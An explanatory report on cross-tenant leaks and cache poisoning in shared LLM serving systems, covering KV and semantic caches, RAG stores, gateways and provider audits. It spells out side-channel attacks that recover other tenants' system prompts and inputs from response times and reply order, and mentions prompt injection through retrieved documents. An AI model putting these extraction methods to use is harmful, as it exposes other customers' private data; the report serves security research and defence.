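# Cache poisoning and cross-tenant leaks in AI serving systems, and layered defences for caches and retrieval pipelines

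## What do customers share when one model serves many of them?

A company that offers a large language model over the internet usually serves many customers from the same machines. These customers share one copy of the model, and the software around it has to keep their data apart. A *tenant* is a customer or user whose data must stay separate from everyone else's. A *cross-tenant leak* occurs when one tenant learns or receives data that belongs to another. A cache stores earlier work for reuse, and *cache poisoning* occurs when someone causes it to hold an entry that later gives other users a wrong or attacker-chosen result. Both failures can happen while the model works as its developer intended, because the caches, document stores and saved conversations involved are outside the model.

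### One request from start to finish

Suppose a software company sells a support assistant to many shops, and an employee of a furniture retailer types "What is our refund policy for late deliveries?" Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes a typical arrangement for such an assistant. An identity provider authenticates the employee. The application then sends the question, with a token proving who sent it, to a program called the orchestrator, which gathers what the model will need. The token must stay with the request because later components cannot separate tenants without it.

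The request may pass through a gateway before it reaches the model. The gateway is a server that handles access and rate limits for every tenant. Some gateways also keep a *semantic cache*, a store of past answers. When a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one, the gateway returns the old answer without running the model. Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* and Microsoft's documentation for its gateway describe much the same procedure.

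To compare meanings, the gateway uses a separate model to turn the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. In Microsoft's example, the embedding of "Hello" starts with −0.0218, −0.0072, −0.0286.

A similarity threshold then sets how close a match must be. Microsoft's sample configuration sets it to 0.15, on a scale where a lower number requires a closer match. In other products a higher number means a closer match, so the same threshold can be strict in one system and lax in another.

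The retailer's question could easily match one that an electronics shop had just asked, and the cache would then return the electronics shop's policy. Microsoft's sample guards against this with a setting that divides the cache by subscription. Without such a partition, everyone who calls that interface shares the same cached answers.

If the semantic cache holds nothing suitable, the orchestrator fetches relevant documents from a store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, a process called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The store is often a *vector store*, a database that finds documents by comparing embeddings, so the retailer's question brings back passages about refunds and deliveries even where the wording differs. Microsoft distinguishes stores that hold one tenant's documents, stores that hold many tenants' documents together, and stores of general material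 open to all. When a store mixes tenants' documents, every query must include a tenant identifier that restricts the results. If a developer forgets it, the search returns the closest matches regardless of which tenant owns them.

The orchestrator now assembles the prompt from standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the retrieved passages, the earlier conversation and the question. The system prompt is probably identical for every shop using this assistant, but the rest is private. The assembled prompt is a single sequence of text, and nothing in it enforces who may see which part.

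The model then processes the request in two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole prompt, and *decode* generates the answer piece by piece. Tenants share the graphics processors (GPUs) that do this work, and the memory on them. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe how the network company Cloudflare runs the two phases on separate servers, which is called *disaggregated serving*. The prefill server computes the prompt's intermediate results, and the decode server fetches them over a fast connection to generate the answer. All machines in a cluster can also reuse one another's stored results. Customers can share machines without sharing cached results. OpenAI, for example, states that it does not share prompt caches between organizations.

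The assistant may also need to take actions, such as looking up an order. An *agent framework* is software that lets a model call tools, keep memory and carry out several steps. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and the framework runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt for another round of prefill and decode. Tenants can share the tool servers too, which carries some risk. Cloudflare's changelog records an upgrade to a library for the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools) to prevent responses from leaking between clients. Cloudflare advises developers whose stateless tool servers had shared one server object across requests to create a new one for each request.

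Finally, the framework may save parts of the conversation for later sessions, often in another vector store. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, ranks this memory among the most valuable targets in the system because it accumulates months of a company's private dealings.

### Keys, values and why a server stores them

Most of the sharing described so far involves documents and finished answers, which database engineers would recognise. The state that the GPU keeps between prefill and decode is less familiar to them.

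A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It produces them one at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. As Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set it out, each attention layer multiplies the vector for token $i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

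$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i1}v_1 + \dots + a_{ii}v_i .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ fits the key of token $j$, scaled using the vector length $d$. The middle formula turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

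Because both sums stop at $i$, later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so a server can compute them once and store them in a *KV cache*. For each token of the answer, the server then computes one new key and one new value per layer and looks up the rest, instead of processing the entire preceding text again.

The saved key and value vectors take up a lot of memory. Kwon and colleagues calculate that OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, stores about 800 KB of these vectors per token (2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes per number). A text of 2,048 tokens takes up 1.6 GB.

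Since $o_i$ mixes in everything up to token $i$ and feeds the next layer, a token's keys and values in the deeper layers depend on all the text before it. The word "refund" has the same stored state in two prompts only if the prompts are identical up to and including that word. A *prefix cache* therefore reuses stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. Some systems also reuse a passage's state wherever the passage appears (*position-independent reuse*), although the stored values then differ from what a fresh computation would give. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) models a service of this type in which all tenants share a single pool of stored state.

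A KV cache is sensitive even though it contains numbers and no text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes KV caches as containing verbatim reconstructions of what users and models wrote. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that, under its zero-retention terms, the company does not store prompts but does hold KV cache representations and cryptographic hashes in memory until the cache entry expires, which limits how long the data exists.

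### Blocks, block tables and matching prefixes

Early serving systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest answer it might produce. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the KV memory in such systems held actual tokens. To reduce this waste, they developed PagedAttention, which is based on how operating systems manage memory. It divides the KV cache into fixed-size *blocks* (or pages) that can be stored anywhere in memory, and keeps a *block table* that records which blocks hold each request's data. Kwon and colleagues built vLLM, now a widely used open-source serving system, around this design.

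Take two prompts of 32 tokens and blocks of 16 tokens, the sizes that Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, use for their own illustration. The furniture retailer and the electronics shop both start with the same 16-token system prompt, and their questions fill the other 16. The retailer's request arrives first. The block table might then look like this, with arbitrary block numbers:

| Request | Tokens 1–16 (system prompt) | Tokens 17–32 (question) |
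|---|---|---|
| Furniture retailer | block 7 | block 1 |
| Electronics shop | block 7 | block 3 |

The server computes 48 tokens instead of 64 and fills three blocks instead of four. It also records that two requests are using block 7, so that it does not free the block when only one of them finishes. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that shared blocks are read-only, so both requests may read block 7 but neither may write to it, and the server puts the answers in new private blocks.

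Only the numbers in the table separate the two shops here. If the electronics shop's second entry were 1 instead of 3, the GPU would fetch the retailer's question. Block 1 is a valid address, so the program would not crash.

To find block 7 in the first place, the server needs an index. vLLM uses *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from data. With $H$ as the hash function, the fingerprints of the two blocks in a prompt are

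$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens 1–16}), \qquad h_1 = H(h_0,\ \text{tokens 17–32}).$$

Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so a match on $h_1$ implies a match on everything from the start. The two shops have the same $h_0$ but different $h_1$. If the system prompts had differed by a single token, neither block would match, even if the questions were identical. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* adds that the server caches only full blocks. In its worked example, with blocks of four tokens, a 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier one, but the server can reuse only eight of them. After a request ends, its blocks stay in memory and can still be matched until the server needs the space.

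SGLang, the other main open-source system, uses a *radix tree*, in which each edge carries a run of tokens and leads to the matching keys and values. In an example from *SGLang* (2023), a first chat occupies one edge, from the system prompt through the user's greeting to the reply. When a second chat opens with the same system prompt, the server splits that edge so that both chats branch off from the shared part. The original design used pages of one token, so it could reuse all 20 tokens of a 20-token match, where 16-token blocks would allow only 16. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes the same principle in current use. Before prefill, the server searches the tree for the longest reusable prefix, whose data may have moved from the GPU to ordinary memory or external storage.

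In their basic form, neither index accounts for who sent the tokens. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, identifies this as the root of the problem, because the key depends only on the text and any tenant who sends the same text reaches the same entry. vLLM lets operators add a *cache salt*, an extra value mixed into the first hash, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries.

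### Why operators share anyway

Memory is the main reason for sharing. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that the KV cache usually fills a GPU's memory before the model's weights do. Running Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Cloudflare could hold about 686,000 tokens in the cache at the usual 16-bit precision and about 1.37 million at 8-bit. That is enough for six agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each at 16-bit, or thirteen at 8-bit. The 16-bit version ran out of room beyond 32 simultaneous requests, while the 8-bit version reached 64 and produced 2,192 tokens per second, about 41% more than the 16-bit peak, at roughly 30% lower cost per token.

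Memory is scarce, and reserving a pool for each tenant would leave some of it unused whenever that tenant sent few requests. The operator therefore has all tenants share one pool, so hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical cache. Because of this sharing, Cloudflare added a check on which pages each request may use.

Reusing cached content also saves computation. Addagada found that the *time to first token*, the delay before an answer begins, fell from 149.6 milliseconds to 32.8 when a prompt's 2,119-token shared prefix was already in the cache of a seven-billion-parameter model. OpenAI discounts reused input tokens by up to 95%. Chen and colleagues raised the share of input tokens found in cache from 60% to 80% at peak times by having their heaviest internal users mark which requests belonged to the same session.

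Some of these savings do not depend on tenants sharing entries. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so a good part of the reuse Chen and colleagues describe must come from within a single customer's conversation. Letting tenants reuse each other's entries adds savings only where their inputs overlap, mostly in common system prompts and popular documents, and the amount of overlap depends on the service.

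### What can go wrong, and who can cause it

A *confidentiality* failure lets someone learn what they should not, while an *integrity* failure changes what someone is told. One fault can cause either. Wang and colleagues consider a corrupted entry in the block table. If the entry is in the attacker's row, the attacker's reply can reveal the victim's text, and if it is in the victim's row, the attacker's text can steer the victim's reply. Either failure can also occur without the other. Someone can learn from response times what another tenant asked while everybody still gets correct answers, and a false document can mislead a whole company without revealing anything about it.

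How much an attacker can do depends on their level of access. The least privileged attacker is an ordinary paying customer. Addagada defines this attacker as someone who can send any request and time the replies to the nearest millisecond, but cannot read the server's memory, see how long other tenants wait or send requests in those tenants' names. This access is enough for the timing attacks on prefix caches. Such a customer can also influence what a semantic cache stores by sending it questions.

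Another kind of attacker can place a document where the assistant will retrieve it. This attacker may have no account. They could be a supplier who uploads a manual or a stranger who edits a public web page. The document can state something false or carry a *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in data that a model reads and then follows.

The most demanding attacker position is control over part of the machine. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who runs an unprivileged program on the same physical computer as the service. The operating system works correctly and blocks direct access to the service's memory, so the attacker uses Rowhammer, a technique that activates one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the row beside it. A dishonest machine operator would have far more power than this attacker. *Confidential computing* is designed to limit the operator's power, using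 hardware that keeps data encrypted and hidden from the operator during processing.

The usual safety measures for language models do little against most of these problems. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a semantic cache hit bypasses the model altogether. When the block table points to the wrong block, the model computes attention over another tenant's keys and values as if they were part of the prompt. Its safety behaviour still works, as Wang and colleagues note, but on the substituted text. An output filter inspects the text before the user sees it, so it cannot detect a leak through response times. It might catch a leaked credit card number, but a sentence about refunds for late deliveries is ordinary text, and the filter would need a record of which shop the policy belongs to in order to flag it.

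Prompt injection is the partial exception. The attack has to pass through the model, so training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text can make the attack less likely to succeed. That training does not affect which documents the store returns, or to whom.

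## Can one customer learn another's prompt from response times?

Yes, an attacker can do this if they share a prefix cache with the victim and can guess roughly what the victim wrote. The attacker sends guesses and measures how quickly the server responds, without ever receiving the victim's text. A prompt whose beginning is already in the cache needs less prefill, so the server responds faster. This is a *timing side channel*, a leak in which response time reveals something about secret data.

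### What a fast reply proves

Suppose the electronics shop wants to know what the furniture retailer has asked the assistant. It sends a prompt that starts with the shared system prompt and continues "What is our refund policy for late", then measures the time to first token. If the retailer's question is still in the cache, the server reuses the stored keys and values, and the first token arrives sooner. The shop can then add a word to its guess and try again.

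The saving per token is tiny. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate it for a model with seven billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU. Computing one token takes about 14 billion operations, and the GPU can perform at most 312 trillion a second, so

$$t_{\text{miss}} \approx \frac{14 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}}\ \text{s} \approx 0.045\ \text{ms}.$$

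Loading a stored result takes about 0.00035 ms. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a cache miss adds about 0.45 ms. These figures are theoretical, but they fit the saving that Addagada measured on the same type of GPU, which works out at 0.055 ms per token. At that rate, someone who times replies to the nearest millisecond cannot detect the saving from a single token, can barely detect it from a block of 16, and can easily detect it from a document of several thousand.

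A hit shows that some earlier request began with exactly these tokens and that the server still holds the result, but not who sent that request or how it continued. The attacker may have sent it, since the server also caches every guess and a repeated guess matches the earlier one. A miss is weaker evidence still, because the retailer may have written "delayed" instead of "late", or the server may have discarded the entry or kept it on another machine. *CacheProbe* (2026) uses the same test to check whether commercial gateways keep customers' caches separate.

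### Recovering a system prompt token by token

Song and colleagues set out to steal the system prompt of a chatbot. They ran it on SGLang with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, on a server with two A100s, and attacked it over a local network. The attack is a loop:

1. The attacker sends the chatbot an ordinary message. The chatbot puts its secret system prompt in front, and the server caches the result.
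2. A language model on the attacker's own machine proposes a likely next token. Song and colleagues had trained it further on public system prompts.
3. The attacker sends the text recovered so far, plus the proposed token, straight to the server and times the first token of the reply. At nearly the same moment they send the same text with a very unlikely token at the end, which should miss.
4. If the proposed token was faster than the unlikely one by more than a set threshold, the attacker counts a hit, keeps the token and moves on. Otherwise they try another.

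Comparing the two requests cancels out delays that affect both, such as a GPU slowdown. With one comparison, the classifier still caught only 88% of the hits and mistook 10% of the misses for hits. Taking a majority vote over ten comparisons improved those rates to 99% and 0.3%.

Song and colleagues report recovering tokens with 89.0% accuracy, using an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests per recovered token. The request count follows from the guess count, since each guess needs ten comparisons of two requests each. It therefore seems to exclude the requests that load the victim's prompt and the irrelevant requests that clear old guesses from the cache, of which 15 were enough.

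The accuracy figure also makes the attack sound more complete than it was. On the half of the 200 secret prompts where it did best, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens per prompt, about a sentence. At best, it recovered the first 81 tokens of a travel assistant's instructions, which took 10,260 requests. Recovery usually stopped because the guessing model reached the limit of 80 guesses per position that Song and colleagues had set, and rarely because the classifier made a mistake.

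### Semantic caches give a clearer signal

A semantic cache hit skips the model, so the reply takes milliseconds instead of seconds. An attacker can send a prompt about a particular subject, in their own wording, and tell from the response time whether anyone has already raised it, but cannot recover the exact text.

Song and colleagues tested this with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, in front of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The attacker tried to find out whether the victim had sent a request mentioning a particular person and a particular illness, such as Alice and heart disease. In each of 500 rounds, the victim sent one request with both the name and the illness, one with the same name and a different illness, one with the same illness and a different name, and two on unrelated subjects. The attacker then asked about the pair in their own words. They detected 407 of the 500 requests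 containing the pair (81.4%) with a single attempt, and 477 (95.4%) with five differently worded attempts.

With five attempts, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, but unrelated requests lowered that average. The rate rose to 15.2% when the victim had asked about the same person as the attacker's guess but a different illness. The attacker can therefore learn that a particular person is ill more reliably than which illness they have.

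Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that the same channel was still exploitable two years later. On a cache of medical questions, their attacker picked the right topic out of ten in 96% to 99% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. With forty topics, the attacker was right in 54% to 62% of trials, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Cache hits were 70 to 450 ms faster than misses, depending on the model behind the cache.

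### Reading the order of the replies

*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of small time differences. When requests are waiting, SGLang's scheduler serves those with the longest cached prefix first, even if that prefix is only one token longer. An attacker can therefore tell from the order of replies which request matched the cache best.

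Suppose the attacker has already recovered "What is our refund policy for" and wants the next word. They use a model on their own machine to generate guesses, such as "damaged", "late" and "online". They prepare many identical filler requests, which end in a token that almost nobody would write there, such as "%". They then send a group of fillers, followed by the guesses and more fillers.

| | Order |
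|---|---|
| Sent | fillers, "damaged", "late", "online", fillers |
| Returned if "late" is right | fillers, "late", fillers, "damaged", "online" |
| Returned if every guess is wrong | fillers, fillers, "damaged", "late", "online" |

The early fillers occupy the server, so everything behind them queues. They also leave their own text in the cache, including the "%", so each later filler matches cached text along its whole length. A right guess also matches in full, against the victim's prompt, and keeps its place between the two groups of fillers, while a wrong guess matches one token less and drops to the back of the queue.

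Wu and colleagues ran the attack against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100, with the server limited to 16 requests at once. They tried three collections of prompts: fill-in-the-blank templates from a marketplace, prompts that give the model a role, and plain instructions. The table compares an attacker who knew nothing with one who knew the template and wanted only what the user had filled in.

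| Prompts | Fully recovered, no prior knowledge | Guesses per prompt | Input fully recovered, template known | Guesses per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in templates (180) | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| Roles (153) | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| Instructions (1,000) | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

The reported success rates of 95% without prior knowledge and 99% with the template count partial recoveries as successes. This matters most for the marketplace templates, because the guessing model failed more often than not on their odd layouts, emojis and typing errors when it had no template.

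In one case, the template asked for a diet and exercise plan and had blanks for gender, age, weight and height. Sixty requests recovered all four: male, 35, 90 kg, 5 feet 9 inches. But when Wu and colleagues measured how many requests the attack needs, they counted only guesses and left out the fillers. They sent one guess at a time, and the method needs more than 16 fillers on either side of each guess, so 60 guesses would mean more than 2,000 requests. An attacker can reduce that number by sending guesses in groups.

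Song and colleagues reported their findings to SGLang's developers in September 2024 and learned that another group had reported the problem the same week. The corresponding leak in vLLM has since been listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46570.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Whether 60 guesses are enough, or 60 billion are too few, depends mostly on how often the attacker can check their progress. Suppose a prompt has $m$ unknown fields, and field $i$ has $n_i$ plausible values. If the attacker can confirm each field before starting on the next, the worst case is a sum. If the cache reveals nothing until every field is right, it is a product:

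$$N_{\text{separate}} = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m, \qquad N_{\text{together}} = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_m .$$

If the diet template allows 2 genders, 80 ages, 100 weights and 30 heights, an attacker who can check each field separately needs at most 2 + 80 + 100 + 30 = 212 guesses, compared with up to 2 × 80 × 100 × 30 = 480,000 for one who must guess all four together.

Which formula applies depends on how the cache matches prompts. SGLang still matches them token by token, while vLLM matches them in whole blocks of 16 tokens, according to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026). On SGLang, the attacker can confirm "male" before trying any ages. On vLLM, if all four fields fall inside one block, a correct guess of "male" doesn't speed up the response unless the other three fields are also correct. If a block ends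 between age and weight, the number of combinations to try drops to 160 for the first pair plus 3,000 for the second. A tenant's exposure can therefore depend on where block boundaries happen to fall in a template.

The gap is much larger for free text. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada estimates that there are about $10^{83}$ possible 16-token blocks. Guessing the same 16 tokens one at a time would take at most 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million, guesses. Addagada concludes that 16-token blocks make it infeasible to reconstruct free text, and notes that vLLM has dropped the option of one-token blocks.

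This protection is much weaker for structured prompts, because the attacker already knows most of the block. If the only unknown is an eight-digit account number, there are $10^8$ possibilities, or between $10^4$ and $10^6$ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch or issuer. A radix tree would let the attacker guess even the full number one token at a time. If the model splits it into tokens of three, three and two digits, that takes at most 1,000 + 1,000 + 100 = 2,100 guesses.

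Block size gives no protection against an attacker who wants to check a specific value. To find out whether anyone has recently asked about account 12345678, the attacker fills in the template with that number and sends it once, or a few times to average out noise. Addagada points out that someone with a list of account numbers could learn this way which customers a bank's assistant had dealt with and when, without reconstructing anything.

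Both formulas assume that the attacker tries values in no particular order. Wu and colleagues needed only 60 guesses because they used a language model to try likely values first. More than 90% of the tokens in their tests took fewer than ten guesses. Names and rare words accounted for most of the guesses. For example, "Frank", the start of "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

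Good prediction also weakens the protection from larger units. Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares text only in units of a set size, from one to four tokens. As the unit grew from one token to four, the average number of requests per token, failures included, rose from 215 to 471, whereas the product rule would suggest that each extra token multiplies the number by tens of thousands. The share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, but predictable passages remained easy to recover. The simulation did not cover 16-token units, but the trend suggests that an attacker could recover little free text at that size apart from stock phrases.

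Yan and Zhang show that, whatever the strategy, an attacker who wants to be almost certain of a secret needs at least $H/C$ requests, where $H$ is the uncertainty about the secret in bits and $C$ is the number of bits that one reply can reveal. A reply that shows only a hit or a miss gives at most one bit, so a random eight-digit number, which contains 26.6 bits, takes at least 27 requests. Real attacks on a block cache need far more, because ruling out one number in 100 million reveals almost nothing.

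### Better guesses

Because prediction is the bottleneck, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTILEAK*, keep PromptPeek's method of reading the reply order but retrain the model that makes the guesses. They first train it on public texts from the victim's field, such as medicine or finance. Then they find the tokens it still ranks as unlikely, which tend to be the technical and sensitive ones, and train it to prefer those to the wrong tokens it ranks as likely.

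On questions about company finances, where most prompts follow similar patterns, training cut the requests a three-billion-parameter guessing model needed per token from 240.81 to 19.29, a 12.48-fold reduction. The gains were proportionally smaller on medical exam questions (from 41.99 to 21.60) and medical research questions (from 628.50 to 208.72). Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage of training, which any competent attacker could copy. Larger guessing models did no better.

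The effect is clearest when the attacker can send only a limited number of requests. With at most 500 requests per prompt, the attacker recovered 2% of the finance prompts using the untrained model and 88% using the retrained one. For the medical research questions, the rates under the same limit were 0% and 11%.

The attacker only needs to know the victim's field for this, not the template, but assuming the wrong field can increase the number of requests needed. A model trained on finance needed 53.8% more requests for the medical research questions than one with no special training.

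### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Most of these results come from servers that the researchers ran themselves, under conditions they chose. The usual objection is network noise, because prefilling one token takes a fraction of a millisecond and internet delays vary by far more than that. Song and colleagues carried out their token-by-token attack on a local network and left noise on remote connections to future work.

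Long documents, however, can be identified from response times. Song and colleagues also built a summarising application on DeepSeek's public service, where all users' requests went through the developer's single account. The attacker held 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and tried to identify which of them another user had uploaded. Treating any reply within two seconds as a cache hit gave 89% accuracy with 5% false alarms over the ordinary internet. A law firm's rival could use this attack to find out which merger filing the firm is reading.

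Noise also arises inside the server. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) timed cache hits and misses for models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between them grew with the size of the model and the length of the shared prefix. It shrank on the faster H100 GPU, and it almost disappeared as more requests arrived per second, because queueing time outweighed the time saved by a cache hit. A timing attack would therefore work best against a large model when traffic is low.

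The attack that reads reply order seems less sensitive to model size than the timing attack. Yan and Zhang reran both types on SGLang. The timing attack identified a token among 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% on an 8-billion model and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion model. The order attack, in the improved OptiLeak version, succeeded in 68.8%, 81.8% and 67.6% of cases on the same three models when allowed 10,000 guesses. However, it depends on one scheduling rule, which an operator can change.

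Eviction, the removal of old entries to make room, limits how much time the attacker has. Yan and Zhang treat it as random, so that an entry survives $k$ requests sent $\Delta t$ apart with probability $e^{-\lambda k \Delta t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eviction rate. If entries last ten minutes on average and the attacker sends one request a second, the target entry has a 90% chance of surviving 60 requests but only a 4% chance of surviving 2,000.

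PromptPeek recovered prompts at nearly full length with up to 200 simulated users, but much less beyond that, because their requests filled the GPU's memory. Those 200 users together sent fewer than one request a second, which is a light load for a commercial server. Newer models store less per token, however, and Wu and colleagues recovered all 153 role prompts in full with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Operators also increasingly move old entries to ordinary memory or disk instead of deleting them, and Pennas and colleagues list cache lifetimes at commercial providers that range from minutes to days. A system prompt is more exposed than a single question because every user of the application puts it back into the cache.

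Load balancing can unintentionally defeat the attack, because a large service spreads requests over many machines and a correct guess misses the cache if it reaches the wrong one. For this reason, Wu and colleagues did not test their attack on a public cloud. The obstacle is shrinking because operators want more cache reuse. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) explains that a local cache serves only requests routed to its own machine, while a shared storage layer makes the same entries available to all machines. Some schedulers also send each request to a machine that already holds its prefix, so a correct guess is routed to the machine with the matching entry.

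Rate limits hinder attackers who reconstruct a prompt more than those who only confirm a guess. No practical limit stops someone who needs a single answer about a single document. At one request a second, however, the 10,260 requests behind Song and colleagues' longest recovery would take almost three hours. Addagada reports that InputSnatch, a 2024 attack that fills in a known template field by field, still extracted diseases in 62% of cases under realistic rate and time limits, but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%. If the provider counts requests per account, attackers can send more by opening more accounts.

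The need to know the template is the weakest of these objections. Anyone who uses the same application can often see or infer its template, and OptiLeak did without one. It remains uncertain how often there is anything worth stealing. Pennas and colleagues ran a detector of personal information over four public collections of prompts and flagged 19% to 27% of the prompts in chat and assistant logs. A small language model could fill in the hidden details in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts across all four collections. The second range measures how guessable the details are, and the detector counts a public figure's name in a news article as personal information. Nobody has measured the share of real prompts that are private, guessable and still in the cache when an attacker probes it, but it must be lower.

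## Do commercial services share caches between customers?

The large providers now promise to keep different customers' prompt caches separate, and recent tests of the providers' own APIs have mostly found no sharing. An earlier audit, published in February 2025, found sharing at seven providers. The separation still fails for many customers who reach a provider through a gateway, because the gateway may send all its customers' requests from a single account.

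### The Stanford audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University tested commercial services for shared caches. They could not look into the caches, so they compared two sets of response times. For the first set, they sent random prompts that had to miss the cache because nobody could have sent them before. For the second, a "victim" sent a random prompt and an "attacker" then sent one with the same beginning. If the two shared a cache, the attacker's responses should arrive faster than those in the first set.

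To allow for network noise, the audit compares whole distributions with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ be the shares of each set that arrived within time $t$. With $n$ replies in each set, the test takes the largest gap between the two curves and works out how likely such a gap would be by chance:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right|, \qquad p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

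Gu and colleagues reported caching only if $p$ was below $10^{-8}$, or one in 100 million. With 250 replies in each set, reaching that threshold requires a gap of about 28 percentage points. Such a strict threshold makes false positives very rare, but weak or occasional sharing can go undetected.

"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested for cache sharing at three levels: within one user's account, between two users in the same organisation, and between users in different organisations. Sharing between organisations lets any customer probe for prompts that any other customer has cached. The paper found this kind of sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI and Fireworks, a company that hosts open models.

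At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem. The audit names only OpenAI, which fixed the cache of its embedding model. When *CacheProbe* later tested Fireworks' direct interface, in November and December 2025, two separate accounts no longer appeared to share a cache.

### One account for many customers

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its users access to many providers' models. By default, it forwards their requests with its own *credential*, the secret key that identifies an account to the provider. If the furniture retailer and the electronics shop both use OpenRouter, OpenAI sees them as a single organisation. OpenAI can then comply fully with its isolation policy and still let one shop's request match the other's.

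*CacheProbe* compared this default route with going to the provider directly and with going through OpenRouter using each customer's own credential ("bring your own key"). For each provider and route, the experiment used 250 pairs of random 4,096-token prompts, with the first 95% shared between victim and attacker. It examined response times and, where providers reported it, the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache.

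| Provider | Direct, separate accounts | OpenRouter's credential | Customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | no sharing detected | 100% of probes reported a hit | no sharing detected |
| Fireworks | no sharing detected | hits faster, $p \approx 4 \times 10^{-15}$ | no sharing detected |
| OpenAI | no sharing detected | 4.8% of probes reported a hit | no sharing detected |

The OpenAI result is the weakest. The study's rule required reported cache hits on more than half the probes, but only about 12 of 250 had one. Still, nobody else would have sent those thousands of random letters, so even a few hits are hard to explain without a shared cache.

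OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply when invited to view it. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the service in *KeyPooling* and found the sharing still there. On one route, the attacker's account read the victim's cache entry in all five trials that used OpenRouter's credential and in none of the five that used separate customer credentials.

Neither comparison quite proves that the credential is the cause, because a customer who brings their own key may also get different capacity, scheduling and routing. Someone had to run the gateway themselves to isolate the cause.

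### Where the customer's identity gets lost

Sun and colleagues did this with five open-source gateways (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API), recording what each one sent on to the provider. They connected each gateway to two interfaces, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and gave two customers separate gateway accounts but the same upstream credential. The test takes four requests. These are the cached-token counts that OpenAI returned through NewAPI and LiteLLM, with the report's two shops standing in for the test accounts:

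| Request | Shared credential | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer sends a long random text | 0 | 0 |
| Electronics shop sends the same text | 1,408 | 0 |
| Retailer sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Electronics shop sends a new random text | 0 | 0 |

The second request is the attack. The third confirms that the provider stored something, since a zero in the second row could otherwise mean that nothing was cached. The last rules out the possibility that the service reports cached tokens for every request.

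With a shared credential, all ten combinations of gateway and interface leaked in this way. Through Anthropic's interface, the counts ranged from 1,066 to 1,074. Anthropic's ordinary message interface caches only requests that enable caching, so a customer who never enables it leaves nothing in the cache to find.

The researchers chose the shared-credential setting, but it resembles the gateways' default behaviour. None of the five selects an upstream credential based on the customer. Three repeat the selection for every request, so buying more credentials increases the exposure, because a customer's prompts gradually spread across all the caches those credentials can reach.

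Some providers check both the customer's credential and a label in the request, called a *namespace*, when they search the cache. The label works much like vLLM's cache salt. At one provider, which Sun and colleagues don't name, two accounts shared entries in five of five trials when the credential and namespace were both the same, and in zero of five when either one was changed.

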